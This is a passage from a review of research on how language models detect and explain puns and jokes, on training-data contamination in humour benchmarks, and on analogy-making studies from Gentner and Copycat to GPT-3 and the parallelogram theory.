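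Smaller classifiers seem to make the opposite mistake and miss real puns. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) describes a test of pun detectors on sentences from the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, which rewards comically bad opening lines for novels. The detectors had been trained on short jokes and failed to recognise puns in these longer sentences. A program that relies on the usual form of a pun will miss puns that lack it, as well as finding puns in sentences that have only the form.

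But the form of the sentence can't be all that matters, because the four replacements in PunBreak leave the rest of the sentence unchanged and don't fool models equally often. The sound-alike replacement fooled six of the seven models most often, and synonyms of the pun word also did well. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that models silently repair the pun, reading "brag gone" or "wyvern" as "dragon" and then judging the repaired sentence. The explanations about "bite" and "the wurst" are good evidence for this, as is Claude's remark about the lamp, which mentions the phrase "biggest fan" although the caption does not contain it. Such a repair requires either some grasp of how the original joke worked or a memory of it, and many of the puns are easy to find online.

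Zangari and Marcuzzo also suspect agreeableness, the tendency of models to go along with what a question seems to assume. They cite the good scores on random sentences as a sign that models have no general bias towards "yes". But those scores come from each model's best prompt. With the plain yes-or-no question, Qwen2.5 called 41% of the random sentences puns. Mistral's model called 74% of them puns when it had to supply the two words and their senses, perhaps because the request implied that these existed.

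Xu and colleagues tested for agreeableness by also asking whether each item was *not* a pun. LLaVA, an older open-weight model, recognised 97% of the sound-alike puns under the first wording but only 5% under the second, so it was mostly agreeing with the question. The change was much smaller for the leading models. The share of broken puns rejected rose from 38% to 58% for GPT-5.1 and from 13% to 27% for Claude. Agreeableness therefore explains some of their false alarms, but Claude still accepted nearly three-quarters of the broken puns under the second wording.

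### Access to sound

The last possible cause is the form in which models receive text. Written text is only an indirect guide to sound, as the puns on words like "lint" showed, and the tokens a model receives are arbitrary numbers that contain no information about sound. This could explain why so many of the invented explanations paired words that sound nothing alike.

*Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) studies the problem in Chinese, where writing shows less about sound than in English. It replaces characters in common four-character idioms with others that sound the same. For example, an idiom pronounced *rén jié dì líng*, which praises a place and its people, becomes a meaningless string of characters for "benevolence", "cut", "emperor" and "listen". The model has to recover the original idiom.

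GPT-4o recovered 62% of the idioms, while three Chinese students recovered nearly all of a small sample. GPT-4o could write out the pronunciation of the altered string 99.6% of the time and name the idiom from its pronunciation 94.6% of the time, so doing both steps in turn would succeed about 94% of the time (0.996 × 0.946). It had the necessary knowledge of pronunciation but often failed to use it when it had to go directly from the altered string to the idiom. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, recovered 98%.

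Real Chinese puns gave a similar result. GPT-4o identified the pun word in 98% of the sentences but the word it stood for in only 71%. Yue and colleagues conclude that models can find the pun word from meaning alone, because it doesn't fit the sentence, but need its sound to work out which word it stands for.

At least for this generation of audio models, hearing a pun was less useful than reading a good transcript of it. *Words at Play* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on 4,434 recordings, some spoken by people and some by a speech synthesiser. On the synthetic recordings, the audio version of GPT-4o named the alternative word for 85% of the puns whose two words sound identical and 59% of those whose words sound only similar. The ordinary GPT-4o got 98% and 67% from automatic transcripts of the same recordings. It also did better on the recordings of people.

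Giving models information about sound does seem to help. In *PunGraph*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of similar-sounding words from a pronunciation dictionary and let them choose the alternative word from it. The F1 score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, rose from 37% to 59%, and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 74% to 83%. The comparison is generous to the method because, by their description, the models got this second chance only on puns they had already answered wrongly, which can hardly lower a score. But without the main pronunciation dictionary, Qwen's score was only 47%, so the information about sound accounts for part of the gain.

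Poor access to sound explains why a model might miss the alternative word in a real pun, but it is a weaker explanation for accepting a broken one. Gemini 3 Pro named the right alternative word for 89% of the sound-alike picture puns it recognised, so it could probably tell "banana" from "soul". More likely, it had already settled on the phrase "soul mate" and then supplied a link to it. DeepSeek-R1's results also count against the sound explanation. It was the best of the models at recovering Chinese idioms from their sounds, but on PunBreak it accepted more of the broken puns than GPT-4o did, whichever replacement the researchers used. A model that is good at finding words that sound alike may also be more likely to find a pun where there isn't one.

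## Jokes and answers the model may have seen in training

A model that read "wyvern" as "dragon" may have memorized the original pun in training instead of working it out. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways it happens. Web crawlers collect published test files, along with blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Developers also train models on question-and-answer sets that resemble tests, and some deliberately include test items to get a higher score.

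A model trained on jokes can memorise a joke, memorise an explanation of it, or learn a more general template. Take the riddle "Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything." If the model memorised only the joke, it can recite it but still has to work out why it is funny. If it also memorised an explanation, it can repeat that "make up" means both "constitute" and "invent". If it learned a template, such as that the answer to a "Why did" riddle usually contains a phrase with two senses, it can fill that template with new words.

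A model that depends on memorised explanations should explain jokes from its training data well and new ones badly, perhaps by repeating what people wrote about a similar old joke. A model that depends on a template should do well on new jokes that fit it and badly on others, and should raise false alarms like those on PunnyPattern.

### The 25 jokes ChatGPT kept telling

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) sent ChatGPT about a thousand requests for a joke in January 2023, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. The same 25 jokes accounted for 909 of the 1,008 they received. The four most common, about a scarecrow, a tomato, a maths book and atoms, made up half of the total. All 25 were on the web word for word, so ChatGPT had almost certainly memorised them.

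About half of the other 99 were variations on the 25. In one existing joke, a man puts his watch in a blender to make time fly. ChatGPT also produced a version in which he puts his money in the blender to make time fly, which makes no sense. When the researchers asked for a joke about machine learning, ChatGPT wrote that the algorithm crossed the road "to get to the other side of the training data set". This joke has new words but no second meaning, as we would expect if ChatGPT were filling in a template.

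ChatGPT correctly explained 23 of the 25 jokes it told most often, including the sound-alike pun about a bicycle that is "two-tired". People have been explaining these jokes online for years, so we can learn little from this about how it did so. Its failures are more informative. ChatGPT could explain the old joke about the chicken crossing the road, but it explained a variation, "Why did the chicken cross the playground? To get to the other slide", as a pun on playground slides and baseball slides. It also explained a riddle that doesn't work, in which a cookie goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized", as a pun on "categorized". It probably hadn't memorised either explanation. It seems to have applied a stock explanation, that one word has two meanings, to jokes that don't work that way.

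Jentzsch and Kersting then altered the 25 jokes and asked ChatGPT what kind of sentence each version was. It called all the originals jokes. When they removed the wordplay but kept the riddle form and the silly topic, it called roughly half of them jokes. The result was about the same when they kept the wordplay but turned the riddle into a single sentence with "because". ChatGPT never called a sentence a joke when two of the three features were missing. They take this as a sign of some understanding, because no single feature was enough to mislead it. But the riddle form mattered about as much as the pun did. The question was also vague, since "What kind of sentence is that?" has correct answers that don't mention humour.

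Models still repeat themselves. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ten replies a model gave to the request "Tell me a funny joke". Three are the atoms joke and four are about a chicken at a séance. In *Persona Generators* (2026), jokes written with ordinary prompts clustered around a few subjects, including atoms and skeletons.

The jokes a model repeats are the ones it is most likely to tell, but it may be able to write much better or newer ones. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models and concluded that models often repeat themselves although they can write varied poems, especially in response to unusual requests. The same may be true of jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting point out that people mostly retell jokes too. But more varied jokes aren't necessarily original. Changing the training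 method produced more varied jokes in the fine-tuning paper, yet one of the four it prints, about an alligator in a vest, was already on ChatGPT's list of 25.

### Measuring whether a pun is a copy

Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A good pun is its own reword*, tried to measure copying directly. They gave eight models a pun word and an alternative word, asked for a pun, and compared the result with a human pun on the same pair. Let M be the set of words in the model's pun and H the set in the human one, both reduced to dictionary forms and without the words that were in the prompt. Then

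Overlap = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|,

which is the number of words the two puns share divided by the number of different words in both together. They counted a pun as original if its overlap was below 0.5.

One example uses "peace" and "piece". The human pun is "Life is a puzzle, look here for the missing peace", and the model's is "When the pie was divided, everyone had a peace." Excluding "peace", the puns share only "the", "a" and the verb "be" out of 14 different words, an overlap of 3/14, or about 0.21.

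The models rarely copied when they had only the word pair. When the prompt also included words from the human pun, such as "life" and "puzzle", copying became somewhat more common, especially in larger models. This may be because larger models have memorized more puns. It may also be because the extra words leave fewer good sentences to write, and a larger model is more likely to produce the same one a person did.

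The measure is rough, as the researchers acknowledge. They compared each pun with only one human pun, so a copy of any other pun would count as original. The measure also misses rewording. "Never believe an atom. They make up everything" is plainly the same joke as the one about scientists, but the two versions share only 3 of 12 words when the pun word, "make up", is excluded. That overlap of 0.25 is barely higher than the 0.21 for two unrelated puns about peace.

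An exact match with existing text does not prove that a model copied it. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) had models turn serious headlines into satire and vice versa, then searched the original collection for the results. It found few matches, and most were simple edits that a model could have made independently.

### Four ways to check for contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a test item is to search its training data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so outsiders search public collections of web text instead. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of such text for *Infini-gram mini*. They cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and counted how many appeared in the collection. They called an item "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings appeared and "clean" if fewer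 than 20% did.

One large collection of training text contained 28% of the questions sampled from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and 40% of the passages from a reading test called SQuAD. The correct answer appeared next to the question in 83% of these cases, and the question appeared without it in 11%. Similarly, a model may have memorised a joke along with its explanation, or only the joke.

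Exact search misses small changes in wording, and jokes are so short that one change can hide a match completely. "Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field" has 76 characters with its full stop, and every 50-character string in it includes the word "award". If a website has "prize" instead, none of these strings appears there, and the joke is counted as unseen.

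A web search can find reworded versions if a person or program reads the results. But it covers only what is online and easy to find at the time, so it misses books, deleted pages and private chat logs. It can also raise false alarms, because a page on the web may never have been in a model's training data.

A third approach is to write items after the model's training cut-off, the date of its latest training data. This rules out exact copies, but a joke written last week may be an old joke retold. Conversely, a model may fail to explain a joke about a recent event only because it doesn't know about the event. Items also stay clean only until somebody publishes them. *Infini-gram mini* found no questions from a 2024 mathematics contest in its older collections, but it classed 10% of them as dirty in web text from January 2025.

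Dates are even less useful for tests that already exist. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked at 12 models and 11 tests and found that every model was recent enough to have seen the questions in nine of the tests. Adding older models didn't help because the few that came before a test were also much weaker, so the researchers could not separate the effect of contamination from that of ability.

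The last approach is to keep the items private, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that private items can still reach a model indirectly, for example when developers train it on another model's output. Anyone who tests a commercial model also has to send its developer the items. Outsiders can't check whether private jokes are good or new.

### How much contamination raises scores

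Another method is to look for signs of contamination in a model's answers. If a model memorised the published wording of a question, it should do better on that wording than on a paraphrase. Xiao and Cheng tested this on small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After adjusting for how much harder the paraphrases were for an uncontaminated model, they found that the training raised accuracy on the original wording by an average of 18.7 percentage points more than on the paraphrases. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such gap.

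The method also missed contamination in models that had trained on the paraphrased questions, because these models did 9 points worse on the original questions by the same measure. Comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions revealed the contamination.

Among 47 public models, contamination hardly changed the rankings. But the method compares models with each other, so it can't detect score inflation they all share. The public models are also old, and Xiao and Cheng warn that the training behind newer reasoning models can hide memorisation from checks like theirs.

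*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a similar estimate. When researchers added three copies of six mathematics and science tests to a small model's training data, its average score on them rose from 42.5% to 53.3%. The gain ranged from zero on one test to 18 points on another. A model trained on far more clean data reached 61.2%, so a high score on a contaminated test can also reflect real ability.

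These tests contain no jokes, and their findings may not apply to jokes. Paraphrasing a mathematics question usually doesn't change the answer, but paraphrasing a joke can ruin it. Even on one of these tests, models that had not seen the questions in training scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased versions because those were harder.

The nearest comparison for puns uses 128 that Zangari and Marcuzzo put together to avoid contamination. They wrote some themselves but took others from memory or websites, so not all were new. GPT-4o's best F1 score was 93% on the established PunEval collection and 87% on these, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 91% to 79%. Most of the fall is probably due to the rewritten non-puns in the new collection, which make it harder than PunEval, rather than to contamination. A collection of 632 older puns from the website PunOfTheDay is harder for the same reason,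 and the models did no better on it, with GPT-4o scoring 83% and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

### Phunny: 350 newly made puns

*What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Phunny, a set of puns made to test models on jokes they hadn't seen. The answer to each riddle is a real word that begins with the riddle's subject but has a different origin, and the rest of the riddle defines that word. The answer to the riddle in the title is "dogma", while "doggy" would not be allowed because it comes from "dog".

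To check that the puns were new, the researchers searched the web for each one. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, then read the top ten results and decided whether a page contained the subject, the definition and the answer. The researchers dropped 20 puns that were already online, which left 350.

They tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on three tasks:

1. **Comprehension:** the model reads a riddle with its answer and the question "Did you get it?", and has to explain its reply. In 700 extra items the researchers broke the pun by changing its subject, as in "What do you call a van that draws maps? Cartographer", where the original had "car".
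2. **Resolution:** the model supplies the missing answer.
3. **Generation:** the model writes a pun of the same kind, either freely or on a given subject.

The table gives percentages for five of the models and for the volunteers who did the same tasks, with 20 people on each.

| | Real puns explained | Broken puns rejected | Answers supplied | Puns written on a given subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
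| People | 87.9 | 90.9 | 85.7 | 88.7 |
| o3-mini | 78.3 | 4.7 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 70.0 | 29.3 | 67.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 16.2 | 79.9 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 | 80.1 |
| Phi-3.5 | 14.9 | 47.7 | 22.4 | 4.7 |

OpenAI's o3-mini beat the volunteers at supplying answers and writing puns, but accepted more than 95% of the broken puns. Its explanation for the one about the van was that cartographers make maps, so a van that draws maps "plays on that double meaning". Another Gemini model explained "What do you call a jar that deals with language rules? Grammar" as a play on "gram jar". Llama's explanation for "What do you call a van that causes destruction? Carnage" was that "carnage" sounds like "caravan".

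"Did you get it?" implies that there is something to get, which may have encouraged these answers. A model could also have interpreted the question as asking whether it understood why a cartographer draws maps. But the volunteers had the same instructions and rejected nine in ten of the broken puns.

The scores make some of the models' mistakes on real puns look more serious than they are. o3-mini rejected "What do you call a car that fixes things? Carpenter", saying that carpenters work with wood and mechanics fix cars. That is a reasonable objection to the clue, but it counted as a failure to understand the pun.

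### Whether puns made by one rule are new

The web check removed only copies of individual puns, and the 20 it removed show that the rule itself was already online. Sixteen of them are about a can, such as "What do you call a can that is a deep valley? Canyon", and so are many of the puns that stayed in the set. A model that has read a list of such jokes could learn to make more of them without having seen any of the 350.

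The rule also makes the resolution task similar to a crossword clue. To complete "What do you call a rat that thinks logically?", a model needs a word that begins with "rat" and means logical. It can find "rational" without recognizing that the answer might be funny. The model also gets five worked examples, which make the rule fairly obvious.

o3-mini's results are close to what a template would predict. It filled in the form very well and accepted almost anything that looked like it. But it did not apply the whole rule every time. When it supplied answers itself, 98% of them began with the riddle's subject. When it judged finished riddles, it mostly ignored that requirement and accepted answers that merely fitted the definition. It had no worked examples in the judging task, so it may not have inferred what kind of joke to expect. The volunteers managed without them.

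Phunny is therefore good evidence against the idea that models only repeat stored jokes, since o3-mini correctly answered hundreds of riddles that the researchers couldn't find online. It is weaker evidence that models can handle new kinds of joke. A better test of that would include puns built by different rules, such as "What do you call a pet that plays in a brass band? A trumpet", where the subject comes at the end of the answer. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest using other rules in future work. The test would also need new puns, because the originals have been public since 2025 and newer models may have trained on them.

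### Old jokes and the knowledge they need

Using old jokes avoids testing a model on events it has never heard of. The Reddit jokes in Loakman and colleagues' Sheffield study date from 2008 to 2019, and all the models' training data extended to at least 2023. The models could therefore have learned about the events behind the jokes, but they could also have read the jokes themselves.

Explanations of these jokes were probably much rarer. A Reddit thread contains one only if somebody asks for it and somebody else replies. When the researchers searched for explanations of some of the jokes, they seldom found any.

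This makes it unlikely that the models succeeded by memorising explanations, but they may have had other help. Replies to a joke often add puns on the same double meaning, which could point a model to the second reading. A model may also have read other jokes about the same event that make the connection more obvious.

New jokes about old events would separate a model's knowledge of the events from its exposure to a particular joke. Researchers could write several new jokes about teenagers eating laundry pods in 2018, and check separately that the model knows what happened. If the model explains the new jokes as well as the old one, its success on the old one probably didn't depend on having read it. The new jokes would have to avoid the original's connection with Super Bowl advertising, since a joke with the same punch line would only be a paraphrase. Testing analogies is simpler, because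 researchers can change a puzzle's rules, for instance by reordering the alphabet, so that a memorised answer becomes wrong.

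## How analogies work and what models solved in 2023

The answer to "hand is to glove as foot is to what?" depends on the relation between a body part and what people wear on it. The many other similarities between hands and feet don't lead to "sock" or "shoe". Solving an analogy takes relational mapping, which means matching the relations in one situation to those in another, whatever the objects are. A model might also answer "sock" just because the word often appears near "foot". To tell relational mapping from word association, we need an account of which relations an analogy depends on.

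### Structure-mapping theory

Psychologists still build on the account of analogy in *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983). It divides a person's knowledge of a subject into objects, such as the sun and a planet; attributes, which describe a single object ("the sun is yellow"); and relations, which connect two or more objects ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as in "the sun's pull causes the planet to revolve".

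An analogy carries knowledge from a familiar subject, the base, to another, the target. Gentner proposes three rules for what people carry over:

1. Drop the attributes of the objects.
2. Try to keep the relations between the objects.
3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones.

Simple arithmetic illustrates the first two. In 3 : 6 :: 2 : 4, all that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first. The analogy 3 : 6 :: 200 : 400 is just as good, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

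The third rule, the systematicity principle, is the most important one in Gentner's main example, "the atom is like the solar system". The nucleus corresponds to the sun and an electron to a planet.

| What people know about the solar system | Carried over to the atom? |
|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | No, this is an attribute |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | No, this is an isolated relation |
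| The sun is more massive than the planet | Yes |
| The sun attracts the planet | Yes |
| The planet revolves around the sun | Yes |
| The attraction causes the planet to revolve | Yes |

"Hotter than" and "more massive than" are the same kind of relation, so the second rule can't explain why only one of them survives. The difference is that mass is tied to the other relations by the laws of motion:

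F = G mₚ mₛ / R² = mₚ aₚ = mₛ aₛ

Here F is the force between the sun and the planet, G is a constant, R is the distance between them, and m and a are the mass and acceleration of each. The lighter body accelerates more, so if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. If the pull were weaker, they would drift further apart. The sun's temperature has no effect on any of this. The equation for the atom has the same form, with electric charges replacing the masses in the first expression. Physicists no longer think electrons orbit like planets, but Gentner's rules describe what an analogy suggests, not whether the suggestion is true.

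In one of Gentner's studies, people wrote interpretations of comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb." Independent judges found that the interpretations consisted mainly of relations. People also gave the highest ratings to the comparisons where they had written the most about relations.

### What an analogy shares with a joke

A joke and an analogy both connect two situations through a shared structure, which a good explanation has to identify. In the joke about the doctor's wife, the patient corresponds to a lover and his bronchial whisper to a secretive one, much as a planet corresponds to an electron in the analogy between the solar system and the atom.

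But the joke and the analogy work in almost opposite ways. The joke keeps the whisper but changes its cause from illness to secrecy, whereas the solar system and the atom share a cause even though their objects differ.

The readings of a joke also compete. A listener has to reject the medical-visit reading to get the point, but can accept the comparison between the atom and the planets without rejecting either. And a joke can use a link that would be useless in an analogy. "Pane" and "pain" share only their sound, an attribute that Gentner's first rule would discard. A model could therefore be good at jokes and bad at analogies, or the reverse, even if both depend on slippage, as Martínez suggested.

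### Copycat and letter-string analogies

Gentner's rules start from a description in which someone has already picked out the objects and relations. In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed Copycat, a program that builds this description itself. It solves letter-string analogies, such as "abc becomes abd; what does ijk become?" Nearly everyone answers ijl, because d comes right after c in the alphabet and l comes right after k.

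Indiana University Bloomington's *Letter Analogy Problems* lists a harder version: if abc becomes abd, what does ijkk become? Several answers are possible, each based on a different rule.

| Answer | Rule |
|---|---|
| ijkl | Replace the rightmost letter by its successor |
| ijll | Replace the rightmost group of identical letters by its successor |
| ijkd | Replace the rightmost letter by d |
| ijkk | Replace every c by d |
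| abd | Replace the whole string by abd |

All of these rules correctly describe the change from abc to abd. The last three depend on particular letters, while the first two use relations that carry over to other strings. Of the first two, people tend to prefer the second. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988) report in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* that almost everyone finds ppqqrrst too rigid for the target ppqqrrss. The same reasoning favours ijll, but a model that answers ijkl has still used a relation, so a test that accepts only ijll would underrate it.

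In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter and Mitchell discuss a variant in which aabc becomes aabd and the target is again ijkk. Both strings contain a double letter, one at the left end and one at the right. A solver who matches aa to kk has to match c to i. The strings then run in opposite directions, so i is replaced by its predecessor instead of its successor, and the answer is hjkk. Most people who deliberately take both double letters into account reach this answer. Without the double letters, the same reversal turns ijk into hjk, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call "downright bizarre". They add that people don't normally swap one concept for another like this without a reason, except in humour.

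Copycat has a network of about 60 concepts, such as "successor", "group" and "opposite", and a pool of tiny programs that look for patterns. At each step it picks one of these programs at random, favouring the more urgent ones. One might detect that two neighbouring letters are the same, another might group them, and a third might link the group to a letter in another string. Each discovery makes Copycat more likely to use related concepts. The choices become less random as a coherent interpretation forms.

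In one run on "abc becomes abd; what does ssrrqqpp become?", Copycat grouped the identical letters, detected that the groups run backwards through the alphabet, and linked a to ss and c to pp. It wrote the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", changed "letter" to "group" and "successor" to "predecessor", and answered ssrrqqoo. In other runs it quite often reads the target from right to left and answers ttrrqqpp. Occasionally it gives a rigid answer such as ssrrqqpd.

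Copycat's designers can trace each answer to the links that produced it, because they chose the program's concepts. Nobody programmed a concept of "successor" into language models, so researchers have to infer from the models' answers whether they have anything similar.

The psychologist Keith Holyoak worked on a rival program, ACME. Burns and Holyoak (1994) wrote that ACME and Copycat were hard to compare because their designers had built them for different problems. Holyoak later helped test a language model on Copycat's kind of puzzle, and Mitchell was among the study's critics.

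### GPT-3 and the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The study used four tasks: digit matrices, letter strings, four-term verbal analogies and stories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2023, and most later arguments about models and analogies started from it.

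The digit matrices imitate a well-known intelligence test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, with numbers instead of shapes. In one example the rows are [7 1] [8 9] [6 3], then [6 9] [7 3] [5 1], then [5 3] [6 1] and an empty cell. Each left-hand digit is one less than the digit above it, and the right-hand digits in every row are 1, 3 and 9 in some order. The missing cell is therefore [4 9].

Webb and colleagues used odds ratios to compare GPT-3 with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, on three of the tasks. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. An odds ratio above 1 means GPT-3 did better.

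| Task | Students | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices, writing the answer | 40 | 1.88 | 1.21 to 2.91 |
| Digit matrices, choosing from eight answers | 40 | 6.27 | 3.28 to 11.99 |
| Letter strings | 57 | 1.76 | 1.34 to 2.31 |
| Stories | 54 | 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.63 |

If students wrote the right answer 60% of the time, the first figure, an odds ratio of 1.88, would put GPT-3 at about 74%. Students varied a lot, and the best one solved every matrix. The second figure is less meaningful because students picked an answer directly, while the researchers worked out GPT-3's choice from the probabilities it assigned to each option.

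Some of the letter-string puzzles included complications such as double letters, reversed order or numbers in place of letters. Most of GPT-3's advantage over the students came from the puzzles without complications. Each added complication cut GPT-3's odds of a right answer by about half and the students' odds by about a third.

The verbal analogies came from four existing collections. A typical question is whether love is to hate as rich is to poor, or as rich is to wealthy. Both "poor" and "wealthy" are associated with "rich", so association alone isn't enough to find the answer. GPT-3 matched or beat people on two collections and beat the estimated average of high school students on a third, taken from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. On the fourth it scored slightly below people.

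### Stories with the same events and different causes

Students clearly won on the stories, which Gentner and colleagues had written to test for higher-order relations. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk realises that he wants feathers for his arrows and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. Solvers then choose the better analogy from two stories about a country that makes computers:

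- A neighbour attacks and misses. The country offers to sell it computers, and the neighbour promises never to attack again.
- The country sells its neighbour a computer in return for a promise of peace. The neighbour attacks anyway, with missiles guided by the country's own computers.

The events are similar, but a failed attack leads to a gift, and the gift leads to peace, only in the first. Half of the comparisons used distant settings like these, and the other half used close ones, such as an eagle and a sportsman.

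Webb and colleagues show the scores in a chart, but we can also work them out from their statistics. GPT-3 made 36 comparisons with close settings and 36 with distant ones. The p-values of 0.0039 for close settings and 0.065 for distant ones correspond to 27 and 24 right answers, or 75% and 67%. Given GPT-3's total of 51 out of 72, the odds ratio of 0.37 implies that the students scored about 87%.

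The researchers report that GPT-3 did not do significantly better than chance in the distant settings. One more right answer would have made the result significant, with a p-value of about 0.029. But the 36 comparisons are 18 sets of stories, each presented in two orders, so they provide less evidence than 36 separate sets would. GPT-4 was nearly perfect in the close settings and reached 75% in the distant ones by the same calculation.

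### What the 2023 study established

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had "an emergent ability to find zero-shot solutions" to a wide range of analogy problems. "Zero-shot" means without training on the task, and "emergent" means the ability arose without anyone training the model specifically for analogies.

GPT-3 can't have memorised the digit matrices, because the researchers invented the format. Webb, Holyoak and Lu stressed this in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), their reply to critics who had reordered the alphabet. The case against memorisation is weaker for the letter strings. The researchers wrote new ones, but similar puzzles had been online for years, including those Mitchell posted in *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* (2020). GPT-3 could not describe such puzzles when asked, which is only mild evidence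 that it had never seen any.

A second argument for the claim is that GPT-3 and the students found the same types of problem hard, with a correlation of 0.39 for matrices and 0.70 for letter strings. But a problem with three rules is likely to be harder than one with a single rule for almost any solver, so these correlations are weak evidence that GPT-3 solved the problems as people do.

A solver that uses the relation in a puzzle should be largely unaffected by changes in presentation that leave the relation intact. In the logic matrices, for example, one column might contain every digit that appears in the other two. Shuffling the digits within each cell keeps this rule but makes it harder to spot. It cut the students' odds of a right answer by about half and GPT-3's by 94%. GPT-3 also did worse on letter strings when the researchers put the puzzle in an ordinary sentence, though it stayed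 within the range of the students.

Results from older versions of GPT-3 are also evidence against a single general ability to solve analogies. A version with extra training on computer code did well on matrices and letter strings but barely better than chance on verbal analogies. The original GPT-3 did relatively well on the verbal ones. The later model may have acquired two separate skills, one for regular patterns of symbols and one for relations between words.

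Webb and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 could use analogies to solve problems. In a classic experiment, a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 found this solution only after reading a story about a general who splits up an army to attack a fortress along several roads. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 missed the solution again until they prompted it to consider the earlier stories. People have the same difficulty. However, GPT-3's training data included information about the original experiment, which may have helped it.

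GPT-3 did worse on a children's problem that involves moving gumballs into an out-of-reach bowl, using objects such as a cane and a cardboard tube. It correctly matched the parts of the problem to those of a story about a genie moving jewels, but most of its proposed solutions made no mechanical sense. The researchers blame its poor grasp of physical objects rather than its mapping. Either way, the example shows that a model can explain an analogy correctly and still be unable to use it.

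### Word analogies as parallelograms

Four-term analogies don't necessarily require anything as elaborate as Gentner's rules. In 1973 David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that people represent words as points in a space, and that a relation is the step from one point to another. To solve "A is to B as C is to what?", you take the step from A to B and repeat it from C:

D = C + B − A

The four points then form a parallelogram. As a toy example, give each word two numbers, one for how cat-like the animal is and one for its age. Let dog be (2, 8), puppy (2, 1), cat (6, 7), kitten (6, 1) and tomcat (6, 8). For "dog is to puppy as cat is to what?", the calculation is

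(6, 7) + (2, 1) − (2, 8) = (6, 0).

The nearest word is "kitten", at a distance of 1, and "tomcat" is 8 away. A solver that ignored "dog" and "puppy" and chose the word closest to "cat" would answer "tomcat".

Subtracting "dog" from "puppy" removes what the two have in common and leaves the relation, in keeping with Gentner's first two rules. But the formula handles only one relation between single words, and it has no obvious way to represent a relation between relations, such as the causes in the hawk story.

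Real systems use embeddings with hundreds of numbers per word, and the formula is unreliable in them. The predicted point often lies closest to one of the three words in the question, so programs have to exclude those words to get the expected answer. In 2020 Joshua Peterson and colleagues found that simpler rules, such as choosing a word similar to C, predicted the full range of people's answers better than the formula did.

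In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) suggest that people may recognise a good analogy more easily than they can produce one. If so, people's own answers are a poor test of the theory. The researchers gave Peterson's 846 problems to six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and had people rate a large sample of the human and model answers on a seven-point scale.

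The raters slightly preferred the answers of five of the six models to the human ones. GPT-5-mini had the biggest lead, 0.18 points. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models offered "shock", which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. The models' lead was larger on problems where their answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did. It was smaller where their answers were closer to C, which is hard to explain if models succeed just by choosing associated words.

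The lead disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers, so it came mainly from the many weak answers that people gave less often. This is partly because the researchers set the four open-weight models to exclude their least likely words.

The support for the parallelogram is also modest. Liu and colleagues used other word pairs to adjust the embeddings to fit the formula better, and the correlation between the formula's predictions and people's ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24. Even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings. Ranking words by their similarity to C still placed the answers that people and models gave higher on average, although the adjusted formula more often placed those answers near the top of its list.

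Some of the remaining disagreement between people and models is about which relation the analogy uses. Asked "diary is to person as biography is to what?", people tended to answer "author" and models "subject". Both answers fit, because a person writes a diary and is also its subject. The formula can't distinguish these readings, since it has only one step from "diary" to "person". Its success in predicting ratings doesn't mean that models use it, because it fit the models' own activations less well than it fit the separate embeddings.

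## The same analogies with unfamiliar alphabets and wording

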